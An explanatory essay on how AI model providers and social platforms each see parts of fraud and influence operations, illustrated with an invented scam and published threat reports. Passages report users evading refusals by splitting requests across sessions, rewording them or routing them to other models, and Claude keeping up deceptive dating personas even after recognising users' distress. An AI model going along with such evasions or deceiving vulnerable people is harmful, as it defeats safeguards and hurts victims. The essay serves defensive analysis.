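# How AI model providers and distribution platforms can divide the detection of misuse

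## How misuse passes from a model to its victims

Some people use generative AI models, which produce text, images and code on request, to defraud strangers, spread covert propaganda or make sexual images of children. Finding them is mostly the job of two kinds of company. A *model provider*, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, runs an AI model for users and can log their accounts, their prompts (the requests they type) and the model's outputs. A *distribution platform* is a service where content reaches other people, such as a social network, a messaging app, an advertising system or a file host. Someone who writes a false advertisement with a model and then runs it on a social network usually leaves a record at both companies, but neither company can normally search the other's records.

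Investigators often describe this kind of activity as a chain of stages. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, set out a chain of ten links, drawing on the espionage, scams and other abuse that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle. They start from the fact that any operation, whatever its purpose, has to get online, so it needs an internet connection, probably an email address or a phone number, and usually some accounts. Breaking any one link stops at least part of the operation, but most investigators can see only some of the links.

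An invented example makes it easier to follow who sees each part of a fraud. A man sets up a sham investment firm, Ostrey Capital, with a website and a resident expert but no investments. He plans to advertise the firm, draw the people who respond into a private chat group, and take deposits for a trading platform that does not exist. The plan is ordinary, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers real networks that worked in much this way.

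### What the model provider records

He first opens an account with a model provider. His email and internet providers already hold records of him by then. What the model provider collects depends on its terms. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version), the company collects a ChatGPT user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It also logs the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the device and the time of each request. The name may be false and the card stolen. But if he loses this account and opens another from the same laptop, the new account's device details may well match those of the first.

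He then asks the model for a home page, a biography of an analyst named Martin Hale, a Spanish version of a sales message and a short text on why early investors do best. The provider stores each prompt with its time, along with any files he uploads. None of these requests is criminal on its face, since honest firms make most of them too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translation, code changes and website building in a "gray zone", where the same request may be innocent or abusive depending on its context. The company's investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging prompts one at a time.

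A *signal* is any observation that raises or lowers the probability of misuse. A request for one analyst's biography barely raises it. Requests for six biographies, followed by a request to make the six people discuss a share tip, raise it considerably, though a long history of routine bookkeeping questions lowers it again.

When misuse is rare, most of the accounts that a signal flags can be innocent. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical million accounts belong to fraudsters, and that a signal appears in 90 of those and in 1 percent of the innocent accounts. A search for the signal returns 10,089 accounts, of which fewer than one in a hundred belong to fraudsters. The other 9,999 are *false positives*, which are innocent items or people flagged as misuse. A single weak signal can therefore justify further investigation, but it is a poor reason to ban anyone.

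The model returns the text, a portrait of Martin Hale and a picture of a trading screen with rising balances. The provider may hold the exact outputs and can compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that anyone else with the same file and the same method would also get. Two companies can therefore check whether they hold the same picture without sending it to each other. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone trims one row of pixels off the portrait. Perceptual hashes, which exist for images and video, stay similar after slight alterations.

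Providers do not keep conversations indefinitely. OpenAI commits to removing a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, though it may keep material longer to deal with fraud and abuse, for instance after a ban. If a fraudster deletes their conversations and nobody notices them in time, the provider may have very little to search when someone asks about the case months later.

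Once a user copies a model's output elsewhere, the provider mostly loses sight of it. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, warns AI companies that their product may be one step in a workflow they cannot see. The warning applies to fraud as well. Some information does come back to the provider. OpenAI has observed scammers pasting in what appear to be replies from their targets and asking the model to continue the conversation in character, which gives the provider parts of a conversation that took place elsewhere.

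### What the platforms record

The social media accounts come next, one for the firm and one for Martin Hale. In practice the order varies. OpenAI's investigators, quoted by CyberScoop, found that people mostly turned to the models after acquiring their social media accounts and before publishing anything.

The social network's record overlaps with the provider's. Under Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Facebook and Instagram, the company collects profiles, posts, device identifiers, IP addresses and the timing of activity. It also collects lists of friends and followers, which have no real equivalent in a chatbot account. The social network can see whether Martin Hale's first forty followers all joined on the same afternoon, but it cannot see the prompt used to generate his portrait.

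He then buys advertisements. The platform has each advertisement, along with records of the audience he chose, the payment, and the people who saw it. Meta lists purchases and truncated card details among the information it uses for safety work. A partial card number can be evidence that two advertisers share a card, but not proof. The advertisements link to the Ostrey Capital website, so the company that hosts the site has a record too.

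A signal becomes an *indicator* when someone puts it into a form another company can search for, such as a web address, an account identifier or a hash. A reviewer's feeling that something is wrong with an advertiser is a signal, but no other company can do much with it. If the advertiser once asked the model to fix his site's code and pasted in the site's address, the provider can find his account with one search for that address.

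People who click on the advertisement get an invitation to a WhatsApp group. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so only the participants' devices can read them. Under the European version of WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company still holds each member's phone number, IP address and device details, and the times they send messages. It can also see the group's name and description and the members' profile pictures, which the encryption does not cover. It deletes messages from its servers after delivering them.

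So the platform can't see the persuasion, which is central to the fraud, unless someone reports it. When a user reports a sender or group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages the user got from them, along with the sender's or group's identifier and the time, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. Reporting an encrypted conversation on Messenger also forwards recent messages for review, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. Detecting the persuasion therefore depends largely on whether the victim has become suspicious yet.

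Finally, a retired teacher in the group sends a deposit. The model provider and the platform can see almost nothing of this step. The banks on either side of the transfer, or a cryptocurrency exchange, hold the amount, the time and the receiving account. Nimmo and Hutchins count bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets among an operation's assets, just like its social media profiles, but neither an AI company nor a social network can look inside them. WhatsApp can tell that the teacher belonged to the group. The model provider might have a screenshot of her receipt, if the fraudster uploaded it for translation. Her bank can see the transfer but probably doesn't know why she made it.

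Suppose she complains, and the social network removes the advertisement and bans both accounts. Removing content or banning the accounts behind it is called a *takedown*, and it affects only the company's own service. The fraudster still has his account with the model provider, and by evening he may have used it to invent a new firm and expert and write a new advertisement.

The ban also doesn't establish who he is. *Attribution* is a judgement, with a stated confidence, about who runs a set of accounts. It usually takes more evidence than a takedown, because a company can establish that accounts break its rules without learning whose they are. Companies tend to word attributions carefully. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a network "very likely originated in Cambodia" and gives nothing more specific than a likely town.

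### Where the division blurs

All this assumes that the fraudster deals directly with the provider, that the provider and the platform are separate companies, and that there is a provider at all, but any of these assumptions can be false.

Many businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and put their own product in front of users. Suppose the fraudster writes his copy with a marketing app of this kind. The app company has his login and card details, while the provider has the app company's requests, in which the Ostrey Capital home page is mixed with restaurant menus and job adverts.

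By default, OpenAI keeps logs of most API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. To tell an app's users apart, it needs help from the company that runs the app. That company can choose to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable code for the person making it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing the username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving the name. OpenAI can use the code to block one person when it might otherwise have to restrict the whole app company, including its honest customers.

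Some apps send their requests through another company's gateway, which forwards them to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how such a gateway can pass the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

A business can also apply for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, except images that may be child sexual abuse material. The business is then responsible for its users' compliance with the provider's rules. Under this arrangement, automated checks could once judge only one interaction at a time, so they were poorly suited to catching a fraud in which each request looks innocent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system, previewed in August 2026, that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the business controls.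 Even so, OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. The evidence stays with the business, which may have no one assigned to investigate it.

Other companies own both a model and a platform. Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI for safety work, along with their posts and purchases. If the fraudster had written his advertisements with Meta's AI and run them on Facebook, Meta would hold records of both. Such a company's services can also share information with each other. WhatsApp gives the example of Meta sending it a phone number that a scam urges people to contact. This helps only while the fraudster stays within one company's products, and he is free to use others. A model provider can also become a platform on a small scale, since some of OpenAI's services let users post, comment and message each other.

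Open-weight models remove the provider's record of use. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it at home, with no account and no company logging the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports a case in which this limited what investigators could see. A ChatGPT user was debugging code that named Llama, Meta's open-weight model, running through Ollama, a program for operating models on one's own machine. OpenAI could read the code because the user had brought it to ChatGPT, but it could not tell whether anyone had ever used the code.

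The original developer is no better placed because, as Potapov points out, it cannot see people who retrain an open model for abuse and pass it on, or enforce anything against them.

Using an open-weight model can still leave a record, however. If the fraudster rents access to the model from a hosting company, that company is the model provider, because it runs the model for users and can log what they do. He may also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people use different models at different points of one operation. A provider that searches its records in good faith may therefore find Martin Hale's biography but no record of his portrait.

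### The work to be divided

Dealing with Ostrey Capital takes four kinds of work: noticing, confirming, acting and informing others.

Detecting a scam means distinguishing the account, advertisement or chat group used for it from innocent ones. The provider may be able to do this earlier, because it can see a fake expert being created before anyone has lost money, while the platform receives the complaints.

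Confirming misuse requires enough evidence to rule out a real investment firm with badly written advertisements. A prompt that asks for an invented expert may reveal what the user intended, and the advertisement shows what he did with the answer. Each record could resolve doubts that the other leaves.

Acting on misuse is the easiest of the four tasks to assign, because each company can ban people only from its own service, and only a bank or other payment company can stop a payment.

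Informing others means sending indicators to companies that can search for them, and reports to the police or to victims. Nimmo and Hutchins argue for sharing generously, because a detail that looks tangential to one team may give another the breakthrough it needs. But generous sharing also exposes the details of people who have done nothing wrong. The record of the Ostrey Capital group, for example, contains the retired teacher's phone number as well as the fraudster's.

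## What only the model provider can see

The fraudster uploads the advertisement for Ostrey Capital to the social network as a picture and four sentences. The model provider may also have two versions he rejected and his instruction to aim the text at recent retirees, which the social network can't see because he doesn't upload them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar gap for *influence operations*, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may see such an operation while people are still building it, whereas a social network usually sees it only once the content is circulating.

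### What the user leaves behind

Users often explain what a text is for so that the model will write something more suitable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network that probably operated from China. One member called the network's social media accounts a "water army", which is Chinese slang for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. In Kenya, another user told Claude to make political posts look like spontaneous remarks from ordinary people, an instruction that nobody would publish with the posts. Users also lie about their purposes, so an admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes people who presented requests for malicious software as work for school cybersecurity competitions.

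When a model refuses a request, it produces nothing that anyone could post, so a platform has nothing to find. The model provider can see what the user does next, which can be evidence of misuse. For example, an operator with links to an Istanbul technology company was using Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. After Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same product. But rewording alone is weak evidence, because honest people also rephrase a request after a mistaken refusal.

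The model provider can see what a user added or removed between drafts. One Meta AI user revised a fake Meta security alert several times, removing emojis and adding device and location details to make it more believable. In a case that Anthropic tied to Russian state media, the user told Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. Readers of the finished text can't see that Claude had flagged those claims.

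The provider can also see that texts posted by apparent strangers came from one request. The Kenyan user asked for 50 posts at a time. In an investment scam that probably operated from Cambodia, people who joined a WhatsApp group found what looked like half a dozen investors chatting about their trades. OpenAI found that the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Once different accounts publish such texts, a platform has to infer the connection from the accounts' behaviour. In a Russian-linked operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", for example, different accounts posted six tweets that came from one prompt.

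Some users paste the instructions they have been given into a chatbot. OpenAI banned a network that was defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A member in Pakistan had asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Facebook could count the posts, but the quota appeared only in the instructions.

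Scammers also paste their victims' messages into AI models. One network of fake law firms, which offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams, used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from targets on private messaging apps. OpenAI could therefore read targets' messages that encryption may hide from the apps' operators, even if the targets had never used ChatGPT.

Operators also use models to produce internal material that they don't intend to publish. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise work schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, then had it score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The Chinese network behind the campaign about American data centres asked ChatGPT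 to edit a report on its Facebook strategy. The report included plans for keeping accounts active when Facebook started removing them, and would presumably have been useful to Facebook's investigators.

Automated use through an API has a pattern that the finished content lacks. One operator, apparently a man in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three false news stories and 15 image prompts. He intended the output for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The provider can see the same template arriving repeatedly from accounts that are supposed to belong to different people, while viewers of a livestream see only a news item.

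### Operations described in their own paperwork

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician soon to become prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI linked the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The six-part plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and an effort to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user paused.

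At the end of the month the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report followed the structure of the plan, without the part on Inner Mongolia. It described a campaign already under way and named some of its hashtags. OpenAI's investigators searched for one that meant "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi.

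OpenAI's models do not appear to have made those memes. If X had sent one to OpenAI and asked whether ChatGPT had made it, OpenAI would have been right to say no, even though it had the plan for the campaign in its records.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and had ChatGPT edit reports on much more of it. In these reports, the user mentioned more than 100 tactics and a team of 300 operators in one province. Some of the claims matched things investigators could check. The user described a website that exposed dissidents' personal details under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and OpenAI had linked a site with that name in its logo to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The user also described a fake obituary for a dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported false claims of his death in 2023.

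It is harder to say how much of the rest to believe. People who report to a superior have a reason to make their work look impressive, but some of the figures were unflattering. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The user also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, so the platforms were catching part of the campaign without having seen the plan. OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove everything in the reports, partly because only the platforms can see some of the evidence.

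"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. Its paperwork concerned individual victims. The scammers advertised an invented dating service to Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT and automation running on OpenAI's API led each man through a series of "tasks" that required larger and larger payments. The company that sold the advertising could see the start of the scam, including the scammers' choice of keywords such as "golf" and "yachts".

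OpenAI could see how the scammers ran their operation. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim's identity and status, the staff working on him, and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take from him in a final payment. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments with names such as "Lead Generation". A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

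A list like that can identify people who are still paying, so it is useful to the police as well as to investigators. It is weaker evidence of how much the network earned. The scammers' inputs suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The victims' banks could check the payments if someone told them which ones.

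Sometimes the provider sees mainly an operation's internal paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that worked through a sham research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with its models. A platform that searched only for ChatGPT's output would have missed most of the operation.

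### When no single message looks wrong

A provider can have nearly all the text of a fraud and still have trouble recognising it. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per real person. Users paid to keep talking. The apps also had roughly one real gig worker for every three invented profiles, and these workers could take video calls if customers became suspicious.

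The studio attached standing instructions to each conversation, which looked to Anthropic like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but an honest role-play app might well ask for the same thing. The false advertising and the payments took place elsewhere, so no single exchange contained the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a small number, including some in which people disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

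The number of personas was therefore a better clue to this fraud than any single conversation. So was the studio's own documentation, which showed that it had designed the apps to mislead app-store reviewers. Anthropic still saw only part of the operation, because another company's model suggested replies for the gig workers and an image model produced the profile pictures.

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. The size of this network is therefore not a reliable guide to the size of the average romance scam.

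### Counting banned accounts and flagged prompts

Two companies have published broader counts, both about cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

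Most of the activity was preparation. About 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malicious software, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or information. Only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. A victim's security staff might notice lateral movement, but they cannot see an attacker writing software outside the victim's network.

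Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify, so it would leave out careful attackers who revealed little.

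Meta counted prompts rather than accounts. Over about a month, it analysed prompts to its Meta AI assistant that an automated classifier had flagged as risky. Nearly 92 percent involved exploit development, which is writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Remote access trojans, which give an attacker control of someone else's computer, appeared in roughly 15 percent. Reverse shells, which make a compromised computer connect back to the attacker and accept commands, also appeared in roughly 15 percent. Ransomware appeared in 1.3 percent and evasion in 1 percent. A prompt could fall into more than one category.

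Security researchers ask for many of the same things as attackers, so a flagged prompt is not a confirmed attack. The classifier detects only what Meta designed it to detect, and Meta cautions that its observations are "shaped by where and how we look".

The two sets of figures seem to disagree badly about how often attackers want help with hiding their software. Anthropic's figure is about 65 percent of accounts, while Meta's is 1 percent of risky prompts. Much of the gap could come from this difference in what is counted. If each risky prompt had a 1 percent chance of being about hiding software, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of asking about it at least once, and would then count as a full account in Anthropic's figure. The users also differ, since four-fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, a programming tool, whereas Meta AI is a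 general assistant. Neither company's figures give the proportion of all its users who are attackers.

### After the output leaves

Providers often cannot tell whether anyone used what the model wrote. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The emails purported to come from a Hong Kong consultancy and were structured like a foreign intelligence service's approach to a possible recruit. OpenAI could not determine whether the users sent them. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify the channels that published the whole output. Investigators can search the public web for a distinctive sentence, but they cannot search private inboxes.

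Users' own measures of success are no more reliable. The Malaysian election service had a dashboard that credited its fake accounts with millions of views or likes for one senior official. The operator's software produced those numbers, and Anthropic could not check them. X, which hosted the fake accounts, would be better placed to do so.

Misuse is hardest to detect when each request looks harmless but serves a harmful plan. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Many of the pieces were ordinary web development, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate web developers. The provider therefore has to connect the pieces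 across sessions.

### Other models

After a refusal or a ban, people can move to another provider's models. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". When Anthropic later published a report exposing an operation on its own models, OpenAI recognised the same actor. Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs alone. In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about returning users led Anthropic to the account with the batches of 50 posts.

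Other people use several models at once. A Russian operation called "Stop News" had ChatGPT write scripts and then video prompts, apparently to paste into another company's model. The operation's TikTok channel showed an AI-generated newsreader, but OpenAI could not tell which service had made him. That service's provider may have seen only a harmless-looking request for a man at a news desk.

Switching can also be automatic. Anthropic investigated a service for life scientists that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. This still left Anthropic with some refused requests to investigate. The developer later changed the service to send such requests to more permissive models without going through Claude. If this worked as intended, Anthropic would no longer see them.

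When a model runs locally, no model provider can see how it is used. A consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting mobile phone communications, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned him, which ended his use of Claude for the design work but did not affect the system's deployment.

People with local models do not always rely on them. OpenAI says it cannot determine why the Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres chose an American model. The user behind the "cyber special operations" reports claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but the user still brought the reports to ChatGPT for editing. If the user had edited the Takaichi report with one of those models instead, OpenAI would have seen the plan that ChatGPT refused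 to help with but no sign that anyone had carried it out.

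## What only the platform can see

The platforms that removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Sanae Takaichi had evidence other than the plan in ChatGPT's logs. A platform registers each account, delivers each post and often sells the advertisement, so it can compare accounts that pretend to be unrelated. Investigators call this behavioural detection, which means looking for misuse in what accounts do and how they are connected, regardless of what they write.

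### Links between accounts

In 2026 Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages (public profiles for businesses and other organisations) whose operators were looking for victims of gift-card fraud, mostly in the United States. They filled Facebook groups with engagement bait, which is content meant to attract clicks and comments. They used AI-generated pictures, celebrity stories and emotive religious or political posts. The scammers messaged anyone who responded to say they had won a prize, then moved the conversation off Facebook, asked for personal details and demanded a fee to release the prize.

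Members of those groups could see the pictures, and might have noticed strange codes in the captions. Meta believes the operators used the codes to track automatically generated posts across the network, much as marketers track campaigns. Only Meta could see that a few devices were connected to a disproportionately large number of the accounts. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria, although the accounts appeared to be spread over many countries.

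A shared device is good evidence that accounts are linked but much weaker evidence of fraud, since families, libraries and marketing agencies share devices too. If the Ostrey Capital Page shares a laptop with one other Page, an agency may be running both. An innocent explanation is less likely if the laptop is also used for the accounts of eleven investment experts, all created in the past month.

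Careful operators try to avoid such links. An Iranian network aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real IP address. Another Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, gave each of its invented media brands separate operators and devices. Meta removed both networks but did not say how it detected them.

Timing can also connect accounts. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, different accounts posted identical text in very quick succession, which Meta took as a sign of scripting. A Russian network renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before it began a campaign about Hungary's election.

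Outsiders can see some of this if the posts are public and they are watching. Facebook also shows everyone a Page's former names and, in some cases, the countries its administrators are in. OpenAI used both. It found that a Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that a Russian operation had acquired it second-hand. The network defending Konstantin Rudnev had six Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered on 14 or 15 October 2025. Four of them showed that their administrators were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Facebook would know which accounts those administrators used and what else they ran.

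One known account can lead a platform to many others. For each suspicious account or Page that Singapore's police report to Meta, Meta has acted against four more, as Sun reported in *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (2026).

### Accounts that have done nothing yet

Meta also disabled more than 575,000 largely dormant Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Someone had used a script to create them in bursts. Meta thinks the plan was to store them until they looked old and genuine enough to use in a scam. Platforms watch new accounts more closely, so scammers have a reason to want old ones.

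Dormant accounts produce none of the behaviour that Meta's usual classifiers rely on. Meta identified these accounts partly by their names, which a program had apparently made by stringing Hindi letters together with no regard for how the language works. Meta compares one of the results to naming someone "SSSSS KKKKK". The accounts also showed unusual registration patterns. A language model could easily supply half a million plausible names next time, but the registration patterns may be harder to disguise.

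Meta suspects that one group manufactures such accounts and another uses them, though it cannot rule out a single operator doing both. If the fraudster bought Martin Hale's account from a supplier, its registration details may lead investigators only to the supplier.

In July 2026 Meta acted against 3.64 million dormant "shell pages" on Facebook and Instagram, using information from the Singapore police. According to Sun, criminal syndicates leave these pages empty so they look like legitimate ones. The syndicates later activate the pages and have them interact with one another to seem established before starting the scams. Meta had the registration records of all these pages, but it was the police who flagged the tactic as an emerging threat.

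Acting before the pages do anything protects people, but it leaves the platform with less evidence to go on. Many honest people set up a page for a shop or a band and never return to it. If 1 percent of the 3.64 million pages were like this, Meta's action affected 36,400 legitimate pages.

### Advertisers and recipients

An advertiser's choice of audience can also be a sign of misuse. One network of more than 10,000 Facebook accounts and other assets advertised government benefits and home improvement rebates to people aged 50 and over, then sent them to scam websites. An advertisement for new gutters is unremarkable on its own, but the platform can see from its advertising records that thousands of related accounts are targeting the same age group.

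Payment records can also conflict with what an advertiser claims about itself. The "International Burke Institute" posed as an academic institution in Israel and used AI-generated analysts in videos. Meta traced it to Russia. The network had spent around $6,400 on advertisements, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. People who saw the advertisements could not have known that some were paid for in quetzales. An unexpected currency gives an investigator a reason to look at where the money came from, though it does not identify the buyer.

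Outsiders can study the advertisements themselves more easily. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes scam advertisements for fake concealed-carry permits that reached millions of people on Meta's platforms, often targeting older people and veterans with AI-generated material. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, counted roughly 7,600 advertisements for apps that digitally undress women in photographs. All came through GatherOne, a Beijing agency that Meta had authorised, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026). However, the researchers could not inspect the advertisers' payment records.

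A platform can also see which users the misuse reached. After removing about 2,000 accounts and other assets belonging to terrorist groups in Pakistan, Meta sent educational messages to about 130,000 younger users with connections to the banned accounts. A model provider could not have identified these users from its own records. Meta deliberately included people with only a tangential connection, which is reasonable when sending a warning but would be a very poor basis for a ban.

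Recipients can report messages that the platform cannot otherwise read, but many victims don't know they have anything to report. People often mistook the gift-card network's engagement bait for ordinary junk. A network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, posed as charities and animal rescues, and the same animals sometimes appeared on many accounts. Donors expect nothing in return, so many never found out that the charity was fake.

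Some complaints to platforms are a form of abuse. The ChatGPT user behind the "cyber special operations" reports described a campaign in which operators insulted an X user named Hui Bo until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user claimed that X restricted Hui's account as a result. A platform that counts complaints without checking who made them can punish the target of the abuse.

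### Six posts from one prompt

Platforms also measure reach, and some publish the figures. This let OpenAI compare the reach of a few tweets generated by the same prompt in "Fish Food", the operation it linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One ChatGPT user generated seven tweets with the prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

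OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was more likely than AI authorship to have determined how many views the tweets got. Follower count is a plausible explanation, and AI authorship cannot explain why one tweet did so much better than another, because all six came from the same model and the same prompt.

Follower counts may not explain the whole gap either. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The larger account's tweet got roughly one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen for the smaller account's. The tweets were worded differently, and the accounts may have differed in when they posted, how often X recommended them and how many of their followers were real.

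Six tweets are too few to separate these explanations. They also can't show whether AI-written posts do better or worse than human-written ones, because there were no human-written posts to compare them with. Testing that would require randomly assigning both kinds of text to the same accounts many times. The view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from the ChatGPT user to the six X accounts that posted them. X might be able to tell, for instance if one device had logged in to all six, but it would first need a reason to examine them together.

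### Does convincing content matter?

Meta says it designs its behavioural detection to catch people "regardless of how convincing their AI-generated content has become". A good argument for this approach is that better prose doesn't hide that accounts share a laptop. Half a million accounts also need devices, connections and someone to run them, however lifelike their pictures are.

Meta's cases offer some support. Every influence operation in its August 2026 findings made identifiable use of generative AI, and Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. One Israeli operation used an AI company's API to write large numbers of comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. A search for duplicated text might well have missed these comments, but Meta removed more than 1,200 of the operation's accounts. Meta also says it usually blocks advertisements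 from Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, before anyone sees them.

The published cases include only operations that Meta caught. They would look the same if behavioural detection had missed an equal number of better-hidden ones. The cases show that AI-generated content does not make an operation undetectable, but they cannot show how often detection succeeds.

The same problem affects the large enforcement figures. Sun reports that Meta removed 65 million scam advertisements between January and late September 2026, and detected 94 percent of them before users reported them. The 94 percent is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it would be the same if another 65 million had stayed up. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images.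 That count doesn't show how many blackmailers remain.

Several of Meta's own cases began with outside information or content analysis rather than behaviour. Information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute. The US National Elder Fraud Coordination Center supplied email addresses that exposed a network of over 2,000 accounts run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria. The investigation of the government-benefits scam started with advertising accounts that a partner had passed on. For one separatist group in Pakistan, image-recognition AI first identified most of the roughly 450 accounts and other assets that Meta disabled, which was possible because the content was recognisable.

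Convincing content can also weaken user reports, another of the platform's sources of evidence, because people don't report a message that has fooled them. Meta's systems contributed to a fall of over 80 percent in user reports about the celebrities whom scammers impersonate most. But scammers have also moved on to posing as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whom victims find harder to check. The fall in reports about celebrities may therefore overstate the fall in fraud.

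European regulators are more critical of the results. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU. It faults Meta for not adopting measures to detect fake accounts created to post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Behavioural detection ought to be good at catching this kind of activity. The finding is preliminary, and Meta "firmly" rejects it, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

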